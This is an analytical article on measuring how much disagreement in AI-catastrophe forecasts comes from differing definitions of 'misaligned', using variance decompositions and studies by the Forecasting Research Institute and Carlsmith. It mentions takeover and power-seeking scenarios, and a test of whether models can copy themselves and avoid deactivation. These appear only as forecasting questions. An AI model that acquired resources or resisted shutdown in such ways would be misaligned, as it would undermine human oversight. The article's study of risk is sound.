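Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method with 76 participants and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two turned out to be ambiguous, which seemed to have caused large variation in the answers. One was about coral bleaching and the other about the number of days on which the water would be warmer than 28°C. Expert review therefore does not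 guarantee that questions about misalignment will be clear.

The facilitator clarified both questions before the second round, but estimates can also change between rounds for other reasons. One participant lowered a forecast of starfish numbers after realising that the reef was near a different town, which corrected a factual mistake. Another replaced an estimate of 60 starfish with 0.6, saying that 60 had been an error. To isolate differences of definition, an organiser could add a round in which the group discusses only what the question means and everyone gives a new estimate before anyone mentions evidence. Most of the change between the first two estimates should then come from changes in how people read the question.

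Forecasters may keep their old estimates even after discussion changes how they read a question, so the spread in the last round can still partly reflect differences of definition. Hemming and colleagues found that participants seemed strongly attached to their first estimates and typically changed only three of their best estimates. Participants typically became more accurate on about two-thirds of the questions where they changed their best estimate. However, the study had no control group, so a second try alone might have helped as much as the discussion.

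This method also takes more time than the others. The reef study took five weeks, and 18 of the 76 participants left after the first round. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for medical researchers, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that preparation takes two weeks to four months and the exercise itself another two to six weeks. They recommend live video calls, which in their experience kept busy experts engaged.

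### Barring the disputed word

A facilitator who suspects that a disagreement is about language can use a test from philosophy. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers considers disputes in which people agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People who agree about every movement can still argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel.

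Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about and that forms part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it is probably only verbal.

For forecasters, the second step means comparing probabilities. If a facilitator bars the word "misaligned", Ana and Ben have to describe the events themselves, and their disagreement disappears. Carla and Ben seemed to agree at 40%, but without the word they turn out to disagree about how likely a seizure of power is. Chalmers calls this kind of apparent agreement verbal too, so the test is worth applying to people with similar forecasts as well as to those who are far apart.

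If each side has its own definition, the facilitator can replace the barred word "misaligned" with two labelled versions. "Misaligned₁" might mean "pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend" and "misaligned₂" might mean "causing harm that its developer didn't intend". Each forecaster then gives a probability for a catastrophe involving each kind of misalignment.

Many disputes are partly about what words mean. If the commentators on the Hugging Face breach stopped using the phrase "alignment failure", they might still disagree about how to prevent the next breach, which is a question about the world.

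The test requires little besides the participants' time, but they have to talk to each other, so it suits a small group better than a survey of thousands. It can also fail if the replacement words are as unclear as the original. Two forecasters who have given up "misaligned" may go on to argue about "goal" or "intended", and the facilitator then has to bar those words too. Eventually they may run out of ways to express the disagreement. Chalmers calls this "vocabulary exhaustion" and warns that the dispute can still be real when it happens. He expects it to be rare and to arise only with especially basic concepts, though it is debatable whether "intention" is one of them.

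A verbal dispute can still be important. Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word can have serious consequences in a law or a contract. The same is true in a forecasting question, because Ana's and Ben's scores will depend on what the resolver counts as misaligned.

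## Calculating how much of the spread comes from definitions

An organiser who knows that two forecasters read a question differently still needs their answers to a version with a fixed meaning. From those answers, the organiser can calculate how far apart the forecasters would have been if they had read the question the same way.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) separated differences of definition from other sources of disagreement between agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Differences in which topics the agencies covered contributed 38% of the divergence between ratings, and differences in how heavily they weighted each topic contributed 6%. The other 56% arose because agencies measured the same topic differently. An agency's rating consists of many smaller scores that a researcher can compare, but a forecaster gives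 only one number, so the organiser has to ask for more answers to make a similar calculation.

### Asking the same people three times

The best design collects three probabilities from each forecaster:

1. Everyone answers the open question, which leaves "misaligned AI" undefined.
2. Everyone states their reading, for example by classifying test cases.
3. Everyone answers again under a narrow definition and under a broad one, in random order.

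The open question has to come first because forecasters who have seen the organiser's definitions may stop using their own. The deadline and answer format stay the same throughout, and nobody receives new evidence between the steps.

Suppose forecasters A, B, C and D estimate the probability of "a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI" this century, and the question doesn't define the phrase. A and B read it narrowly, counting only an AI system that seizes power against its developer's wishes. C and D read it broadly, counting any AI catastrophe that the developer didn't intend, including such a seizure.

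| Forecaster | Own reading | Open question | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Narrow | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| B | Narrow | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| C | Broad | 30% | 6% | 30% |
| D | Broad | 45% | 12% | 45% |

Each open answer here equals the answer under the definition that the forecaster already had in mind. Real answers won't match so neatly.

The closest precedent is an economics study, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and colleagues, 2025), in which 146 research teams estimated three times how a US immigration policy affected eligible people's chances of working full-time. In the first round the teams made most of the choices themselves, in the second the organisers specified exactly which people to compare, and in the third they also supplied cleaned data. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points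 in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Every team did the rounds in the same order, so practice could also have affected the later results. A forecasting organiser can check for such effects between the two fixed definitions by randomising their order.

### Variance between and within readings

The variance of a set of answers is their average squared distance from the mean. The four open answers have a mean of 22.5%, so their variance is:

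(17.5² + 12.5² + 7.5² + 22.5²) / 4 = 256.25

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits this figure into two parts. If *Y* is a forecaster's answer and *R* is their reading:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *R*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *R*)]

The first term is the variance of the average answers for each reading. A and B average 7.5%, and C and D average 37.5%. Both averages are 15 points from the overall mean, so this term is 15² = 225. The second term is the average variance among people who share a reading. A and B are each 2.5 points from their own average, and C and D are each 7.5 points from theirs, so this term is (2.5² + 7.5²) / 2 = 31.25.

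The two terms add up to 256.25, and 225 is 88% of that. (Spreadsheets often divide by one less than the number of answers, in which case the parts no longer add up to the total.)

Definitions may account for less than 88% of the spread, because people who read the question broadly may also be more worried about AI. Perhaps worried people think of more ways for it to go wrong. If all four forecasters had repeated their open answers under both fixed definitions, the definitions would have made no difference to anyone's answer, but 88% of the variance in the open answers would still lie between readings.

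Wage researchers have to avoid a similar mistake. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, considers a labour market in which men are better educated than women on average and employers also discriminate against women. A regression that ignores sex will attribute some of the effect of discrimination to education, because education is correlated with sex. Likewise, how forecasters read a question can be correlated with how worried they are, so a regression that ignores worry can attribute some of its effect to their reading.

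The percentage also depends on how finely the organiser sorts the readings. If each of the four forecasters had their own category, there would be no differences within categories, so 100% of the variance would lie between readings whatever the forecasters believed. Organisers should therefore decide on the categories before they see the probabilities.

### Splitting the gap two ways

On the open question, C and D answer 30 points higher on average than A and B. The answers under the fixed definitions show how much of this gap would remain if everyone used the same definition.

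Under the narrow definition, C and D average 9%, only 1.5 points more than A and B. On this calculation, 1.5 points of the gap come from differences of belief and 28.5 from differences of definition. Under the broad definition, A and B average 32.5%, 5 points less than C and D, so 5 points come from belief and 25 from definition.

The two results correspond to two routes from A and B's average to C and D's:

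- Change the beliefs first, then the definition: 7.5% → 9% → 37.5%.
- Change the definition first, then the beliefs: 7.5% → 32.5% → 37.5%.

The routes give different results because the pairs disagree about the events that only the broad definition includes, such as electricity grid failures. These events add 25 points to A and B's average and 28.5 points to C and D's. This 3.5-point difference is a real disagreement, but it affects the forecasts only under the broad definition.

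Economists have the same difficulty with the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which Jann explains. The method splits the average wage gap between two groups, such as men and women, into a part explained by differences in characteristics like education and experience, and an unexplained part. To calculate the explained part, a researcher has to decide how much a year of education is worth, but employers may reward it differently for men and women. Ronald Oaxaca called this an "index number problem".

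*Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* (Giesecke and Jann, 2024) uses data on 5,462 people to show how much the choice of rates can matter. Education and experience explain 44% of the gap between men and women in the logarithm of wages if the calculation uses men's rates of reward, 36% if it uses women's, and 40% if it uses the average of the two.

This method requires less estimation with forecasters than with workers, because C can report a probability under A's definition. Economists have to estimate what a particular woman would earn if employers paid her as a man, since nobody can observe it.

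Averaging the two results for the forecasters gives 26.75 definitional points and 3.25 substantive ones. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa also used simple averages in 1955 to break down differences between two populations' rates, such as death rates, according to *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025). The average is a fair summary if there is no reason to prefer either definition. But it doesn't describe anyone's disagreement about a particular event, so an organiser who cares mainly about seizures of power should use the narrow split of 28.5 and 1.5.

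Jann also describes a three-part version that requires no such choice. Here it would give 25 points for the definition, 1.5 for beliefs about seizures, and 3.5 for the combination of a broader definition with different beliefs about what it adds. This is more informative than the average but harder to summarize in a headline.

Researchers often treat the unexplained part of a wage gap as a measure of discrimination, but Jann warns that it also includes the effects of anything they didn't observe. The substantive part of a forecasting gap has the same weakness. If C and D took "this century" to include the year 2100 and A and B didn't, the effect would appear as a difference of belief, because neither definition mentions dates.

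### Checking that the broad answer is at least as high

Every event that counts under the narrow definition also counts under the broad one, so nobody should give the narrow event a higher probability. All four forecasters pass this test.

Suppose a fifth forecaster, E, gives 20% under the narrow definition and 12% under the broad one. E may have typed a number in the wrong box, or may have thought that the broad question covered only catastrophes other than seizures of power. In the second case, E's probability under the intended broad definition is between 20% and 32%, depending on how likely E thinks it is that both kinds of catastrophe will happen. The organiser should ask E which explanation is right before correcting or excluding anything.

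AI Impacts couldn't check individuals in this way, because each respondent saw only one version. With repeated answers, an organiser can.

The check works only if every event that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one. Some people wouldn't call a bloodless takeover a catastrophe, so the broad definition in the example explicitly includes seizures of power. Without those words, a forecaster could coherently give the narrow event the higher probability.

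If someone gives 50% to the open question, 10% under the narrow definition and 40% under the broad one, they probably read the open question more broadly than either definition, perhaps by including terrorists who use AI. The organiser may need a third definition to check this.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a forecaster understood both definitions. If C had overlooked the change and answered 30% both times, C would have passed. Identical answers can be sincere, since a forecaster may see no risk apart from a seizure of power, but they justify a follow-up question. It is also better not to build the rule into the answer form, because forecasters whose answers the software rejects may just raise one number until it accepts them, and the organiser will never learn that they misread the question.

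### Percentages and log-odds

The variance of the answers under a fixed definition measures the substantive spread directly. It is 8.19 under the narrow definition and 62.5 under the broad one, compared with 256.25 for the open question. Fixing the narrow definition removes 97% of the variance, and fixing the broad one removes 76%.

On these figures, the forecasters seem to disagree almost eight times as much about unintended catastrophes in general as about seizures of power, but this may exaggerate the difference because low probabilities leave less room for disagreement in percentage points. Under the narrow definition, A's 5% and D's 12% are only 7 points apart, although D considers a seizure of power more than twice as likely as A does.

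Log-odds treat such ratios more evenly. For a probability *p*:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes about −2.2 and 1% becomes about −4.6. Repeating the calculations on this scale gives the following results.

| | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, open question | 256.25 | 1.17 |
| Variance, narrow definition | 8.19 | 0.15 |
| Variance, broad definition | 62.5 | 0.13 |
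| Share of open variance between readings | 88% | 90% |
| Definitional share of the gap, narrow definition fixed | 95% | 90% |
| Definitional share of the gap, broad definition fixed | 83% | 89% |

On either scale, most of the spread in this example comes from definitions, but the forecasters no longer disagree more under the broad definition. The two ways of splitting the gap also give almost the same answer, because moving from the narrow definition to the broad one multiplies both pairs' odds by about six.

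When somebody gives a very small probability, the choice of scale can change whether most of the spread appears to come from definitions. Suppose A had answered the open question with 0.001% instead of 5%. In percentage points, the share of variance between readings would fall only from 88% to 87%. In log-odds, it would fall from 90% to 48%, because A and B, who share a reading, would be extremely far apart on that scale.

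Which result is more useful depends on the purpose. A government comparing expected deaths will care more about the difference between 30% and 45% than about the difference between 0.001% and 0.1%. Someone studying why sceptics and worried experts disagree may care more about the second difference. Jann describes the Blinder–Oaxaca method as suited to outcomes without upper or lower limits, which favours log-odds.

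But log-odds also give a lot of weight to differences that forecasters may not mean seriously. The public's estimates fell so far when the Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to odds that I doubt most people can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so an organiser has to replace it with a small number, and the choice between 0.1% and 0.001% could decide the result. I would trust a result that holds on both scales. If it doesn't, I would look for the one or two tiny probabilities responsible.

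### Giving each person only one wording

If asking everyone for three answers is too much, an organiser can randomly assign each person the open question, the narrow definition or the broad one, as AI Impacts did with its three versions. This shortens the survey and keeps people from repeating an earlier answer.

In large groups of people who think like the four forecasters, the average answers would be about 22.5%, 8.25% and 35%, and the variances about 256, 8 and 62. Random assignment can therefore show how far each definition moves the average and how much of the spread disappears when everyone uses it, which will be enough for many surveys.

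This method can't show how any one person would answer under another definition. Someone who gives 12% under the narrow definition might give 25% or 45% under the broad one. The organiser therefore can't check individuals for incoherent answers or explain the gap between two particular forecasters, such as a well-known sceptic and a well-known pessimist. The organiser also can't tell whether people who read the open question broadly are more worried.

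Collecting everyone's reading before assigning the wordings solves the last problem. Each person would see the open question, classify some test cases without giving a probability, and then receive one wording at random. The organiser could compare broad and narrow readers' answers under the same definition, and split the gap between the two groups both ways. But classifying the cases may change how people read the open question if they receive it afterwards.

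Random assignment also needs many people, because estimates of spread are less precise than estimates of averages. If the answers follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimated from *n* people is about √(2 / (*n* − 1)) of the true variance, or 20% with 50 people in each group. Forecasts of catastrophe usually include a few very high answers, which make the estimate even less reliable.

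### What can distort the result

Forecasters may stay too close to their first answer, as participants in the Great Barrier Reef study seemed to. If C and D moved only halfway from their open answers to the answers they would otherwise have given under the narrow definition, they would answer 18% and 28.5%. The definitional part of the gap would then appear to be 14.25 points instead of 28.5, and the organiser would greatly overestimate how much the forecasters disagree about AI.

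Forecasters may keep their later answers close to the one they gave to the open question. Randomising the order of the two definitions doesn't prevent this, because everyone has already answered the open question. Hiding the earlier answers and waiting a week or two may help. A better test is to add a group that sees only one of the fixed definitions. If this group's answers differ from those of people who answered the open question first, the earlier answer probably had an effect. Forecasters who see two definitions in a row may instead exaggerate the difference between them, because they guess that the organiser expects a large one.

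People also give somewhat different answers to the same question on different days. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With two people in each group, it would contribute on average 4.5 of the 31.25 units of variance within readings, which would otherwise look like disagreement. The 1.5-point substantive gap would have a standard error of 3 points, so the organiser couldn't tell which pair was more worried about a seizure of power. To estimate the noise, an organiser can repeat one of the fixed questions later, without warning. Noise may be a serious problem even among specialists. In the immigration study, the correlations between teams' estimates in one round and the next were only 0.20 and 0.08, though the changes in the task may account for some of that.

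Small panels make these estimates less certain. If D had missed the survey, the only broad reader would have been C, whose answers are lower than the average of A's and B's under both definitions. The substantive gap would have changed from 1.5 points to −1.5 under the narrow definition, and from 5 to −2.5 under the broad one. A negative gap is possible and means that differing definitions had masked an opposite difference of belief, but here it would depend entirely on whether one person took part.

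Jann finds it "astonishing" how little attention users of the wage method have paid to such uncertainty, since most studies report only point estimates. An organiser can measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of panels at random from the real one and repeats the calculation for each. The same person can appear more than once in a drawn panel. The draws should keep each person's reading and answers together, so that the number of broad readers also varies between panels. With four people the resulting range would be too wide to be useful, and even 40 may not be enough.

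Finally, people can read the fixed definitions differently. This was probably the problem in the second round of the immigration study. The organisers specified exactly whom to count as affected by the policy, but only 20–25% of teams followed every part of the specification. Some mistakes were tiny, such as including people who had arrived at 16 when the limit was under 16. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute much of the increased spread to these departures from the specification. The estimates formed two clusters, and the teams that followed the specification exactly tended to be in the one closer to the third round's results.

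An organiser who attributed all the spread under a shared definition to differences of belief would have mistaken these errors for disagreement about the policy. Organisers of forecasts can address this by also having people classify a few test cases under each fixed definition, then repeating the analysis with only those who classify them correctly. Both results are worth reporting, since careful readers may have different beliefs from careless ones.

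### What to publish

A report that says what share of the spread is definitional should include:

- the full text of the open question and of each definition, with the order in which forecasters saw them
- every forecaster's reading and answers, without names
- the variance under each wording, in percentage points and in log-odds
- the split of the gap under each definition, with the average as an optional extra
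- a range of uncertainty for each result, and an estimate of the noise
- how many people gave a higher probability to the narrow event, how many misclassified the test cases, and what the organiser did about them

The headline should name the comparison and give both results. For the four forecasters, it could read "Definitions account for between 83% and 95% of the gap between narrow and broad readers." The headline "Disagreement about AI risk is 90% definitional" would be wrong because it applies a result from one question and one panel to the whole debate.

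It is also important to specify what the percentage is a share of. *Why They Disagree* compared podcast guests' arguments and found that only about 4% of the root disagreements about existential risk were definitional. A root disagreement is one that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another. That 4% is a share of clashes between premises, while the 88% in the example is a share of squared distances between probabilities. Both could be true of the same people, since a single difference of definition can move a forecast by 30 points.

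Some organisers will have promised not to release individual answers. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method needs only group rates, so researchers can use it without revealing anyone's data. Likewise, if the organiser publishes the average open, narrow and broad answers for each group of readers, anyone can recalculate both splits of the gap between readings in percentage points. To recalculate the spread as well, they would also need the size of each group and the variance of its answers under each wording, but publishing these figures for a group as small as two would reveal the individual answers.

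## What disagreement remains under a shared definition

Real forecasters who received a shared definition in 2023 still gave widely different forecasts, whereas the four invented forecasters in the previous section nearly agreed about seizures of power once they shared a definition.

### Eight weeks with one definition

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose definition of existential catastrophe Greenblatt criticised. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts). In the institute's 2022 tournament, all eleven had put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1%. They had also stood out for good rationales and a cooperative manner. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute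 expected them to answer above 10%. It found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searching more widely.

The institute picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The relevant result is the change in the gap.

The project ran through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for worrying about AI. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views.

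Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. AI counted as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would believe that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without developments in AI after 2022. The definition didn't require misalignment.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
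|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Participants who went up | 0 | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typing error |
| Participants who went down | 6 | 4 |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the discussion probably caused little of that change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

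Adversarial collaborations elsewhere have a mixed record too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run joint studies that showed when each side's intuition held, but nobody can run such a study on the year 2100.

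At least two of the institute's participants changed their forecasts partly because they reconsidered what the definition covered. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that leaves some people alive, which the definition may not count. A sceptic who began at 0.1% had focused on the phrase "million years" in the definition of collapse and overlooked that a disaster this century could count even if the last people died long after 2100. Noticing this was one reason the sceptic went up to 0.3%. The sceptic then went down to 0.2% after working out that world output below $1 trillion implied the death of at least about 85% of humanity.

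### A lower death toll and a longer horizon

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how likely AI is to kill most of humanity, not only about whether a few people would survive. The institute checked this by asking for the probability that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

At a participant's suggestion, the institute then surveyed both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. AI might cause extinction deliberately, by accident or because people misuse it. It might cut the population to less than half its 2023 level. Or people might become so unhappy that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 in the median country, either because humans use AI to do harm or because AI lowers well-being without anyone directing it to. (In 2020–22 the median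 country was Bolivia, at 5.7.)

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because each row is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100%, which gives totals of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. How much smaller this gap is than the original one depends on the scale used to measure it.

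| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 3.8 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.4 |

Widening the outcome makes the gap larger in percentage points but closes about two-thirds of it in log-odds. Lengthening the horizon as well reduces the gap to half its original size in percentage points and closes more than nine-tenths of it in log-odds.

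The bottom row describes a different event from the top one, and the sceptics expect much of the trouble to come later, so comparing the rows doesn't show that the original gap was mostly about wording. Taken at face value, the medians even make the sceptics the more pessimistic group about the centuries after 2100. If none of these outcomes happens by 2100, the sceptics' medians imply a roughly 35% chance that one happens by 3023, compared with 6% for the concerned group.

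The groups also disagree about timing on AI itself. Both put the chance of AI outperforming humans in 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%, the near-identical forecasts that Karger mentioned. But the median date by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics argued that the remaining tasks might be important ones, that robots would lag behind, and that people might not deploy such systems widely. These are claims about the world, but a forecaster who saw only the two figures near 90% would not learn of them.

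### What the short-range questions explained

The institute also wanted questions that would resolve soon and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 questions, all but one resolving by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

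The best question for narrowing the gap asks whether METR, or a similar project, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Two participants, whom the report calls Yael and Blake, show how much it would help. Yael put the catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, they would be 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly move. If it is no, they would be 19.2 points apart. The institute combined their forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect is:

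0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about 1 point less than today, or 5%. The institute's own measure, based on logarithmic scores, gives 5.35%. Yael and Blake were the median pair. Other pairs would converge more, and some would end up further apart.

This doesn't show that 95% of the disagreement concerns the years after 2030. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so the sceptics couldn't have thought it likely that they would become much more worried. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of.

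Participants had doubts about the wording as well. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have METR's three capabilities in a very weak form. Another thought safety organisations had "powerful incentives" to conclude that a model had passed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong was unsure how demanding one criterion was. The reader thought one version of it would take a team of human engineers for models that need specialised hardware.

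A clearer example is a question that asks whether world output will exceed its previous record by at least 15% in some year by 2070. Vincent, a concerned participant, would put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 60% if the answer is yes and about 14% if it is no, because AI that can transform the economy probably has a lot in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella, also on the concerned side, would put it at 1% if the answer is yes and about 20% if it is no. She had noticed that the fine print excludes production by AI "not under the control of humans", so a yes would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Vincent's explanation doesn't mention that clause. He may have overlooked it, in which case he and Stella were answering different questions, or he may have read it and thought such control wouldn't last, in which case they disagreed about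 AI.

Rosenberg et al. credit their colleague Alex Lawsen with a more general version of this problem. When told that an AI has "resisted shutdown", someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against a government, while a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the criteria. They then update their beliefs differently, although they might update the same way if they saw the same event. Better wording would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because people's beliefs about AI influence which events they imagine.

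The answers were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When the institute asked again, with some clarifications and about an hour to think, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

### Superforecasts of Carlsmith's premises

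A second exercise from 2023 divided the risk into steps. The forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and estimate the probability of each of its six premises, assuming the earlier ones held. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their estimates with Carlsmith's original figures. The superforecasters gave far lower probabilities for the last three premises.

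| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking has a high impact, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises are true by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

The probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a 49-fold difference. The totals differ only fivefold, so these premises more than explain the gap. Given their answers to these premises, the superforecasters' total is higher than one person could consistently give. That can happen when a group combines its answers to each premise separately, since different members may give high probabilities to different premises.

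The eightfold difference on the disempowerment premise is about what AI systems will manage to do and whether people can stop them. The difference on the last premise is harder to classify, because forecasters must assume humanity has permanently lost power and judge whether that is an existential catastrophe. Some of this difference may be factual, since AI systems might treat powerless humans well or badly. The rest is about what counts as an existential catastrophe, as with the two people who expected the same future but gave P(doom)s of 90% and 5%.

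If the superforecasters had given the last premise Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, their overall probability would have risen from 1% to roughly 2.4%, closing about a third of the gap with Carlsmith in percentage points and half of it in log-odds. Carlsmith defined his terms with unusual care, but a difference of definition may still have remained. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Carlsmith moved slightly towards the superforecasters after seeing their answers. The superforecasters had also answered a simpler question, giving a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, not counting AGI that arrives after 2070. This is higher than their 1% for the six premises, but the deadline is 130 years later, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the list of premises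 lowered their answers.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggests that the framing of Carlsmith's premises may affect the resulting estimate. It objects that they are framed around avoiding a catastrophe, when they could be framed around reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Suppose a forecaster lists five things that must all go wrong for humanity to perish and gives each a 50% chance, which makes the chance of catastrophe 3%. If the same forecaster lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 67%, even though none of the ten estimates looks unreasonable by itself.

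The institute's participants split along the same line. One of them called the sceptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's first argument, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

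### Whether misreading could explain the gap

If forecasts still differ under a shared definition, the gap is good evidence of substantive disagreement, provided that the remaining differences in interpretation are too small to produce it. In the institute's project, they probably were too small. The sceptic who reconsidered the definition of collapse at most tripled a forecast, and also had other reasons for the change. If every sceptic had read the definition too narrowly and should triple their answer, and every concerned participant had read it too broadly and should halve theirs, the medians would become 0.36% and 10%, still 28 times apart. Ana's and Ben's readings of an undefined phrase produced only an eightfold difference, and an outcome as specific as extinction leaves much less to interpret.

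The exact ratio is less reliable. One sceptic argued "endlessly" about the number of zeroes in a forecast, then raised it a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, using, by their own account, very little logic.

The participants' reasons also suggest a disagreement about the world that doesn't depend on how "misaligned" is defined. The sceptics thought that killing everyone is very hard, that few possible goals would lead an AI to try, and that society would react to early warnings. The concerned group thought that many goals would give an AI a reason to remove humans, and that competition would make developers careless.

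These reasons reflected different views of evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted. A commenter on the announcement wondered whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Neither explanation depends on how people read the question.

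Past accuracy doesn't show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall.

However, we can't tell from the project what share of the original disagreement came from definitions, because it didn't start with a version of the question that left the terms undefined. The gap between 20% and 0.12% is the disagreement that remained under a shared definition, among people chosen because they disagreed.

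### One definition or several

Critics of fixed definitions argue that they get people to agree on a question nobody cares about. If a writer replaces "doom" with a population below one million, everyone forecasts the same event, but the question may no longer cover the outcome that worried people in the first place. Greenblatt objected to the institute's definition on these grounds. The concerned participant who came down from 65% to 55% illustrates the problem, because a reader who saw only the 55% would not learn that the participant also put 10% on a takeover without extinction. The institute acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

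The institute's experience supports only half of this complaint, since its definition produced hardly any agreement. Relevance is the more serious problem. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. For a reader who shares that view, the largest disagreement in the project has little practical importance, however well the definition worked.

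Writers don't have to choose a single definition, though. They can fix several and ask about them side by side, as the institute did in its survey of long-term outcomes. These are some of the medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
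| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Life ratings fall below 4 because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Life ratings fall below 4 because of AI that nobody directed to do so | 1% | 2.5% |
| AI is widely used and life ratings rise above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |

The groups disagree most about AI that sets out to kill everyone. They are much closer on people who use AI to do so, and the sceptics are slightly more worried than the concerned group about misery without mass death. The concerned group is also nearly three times as likely to expect the happiest future on the list. The figures of 20% and 0.12% don't show any of this, and a single broader definition would have hidden it too.

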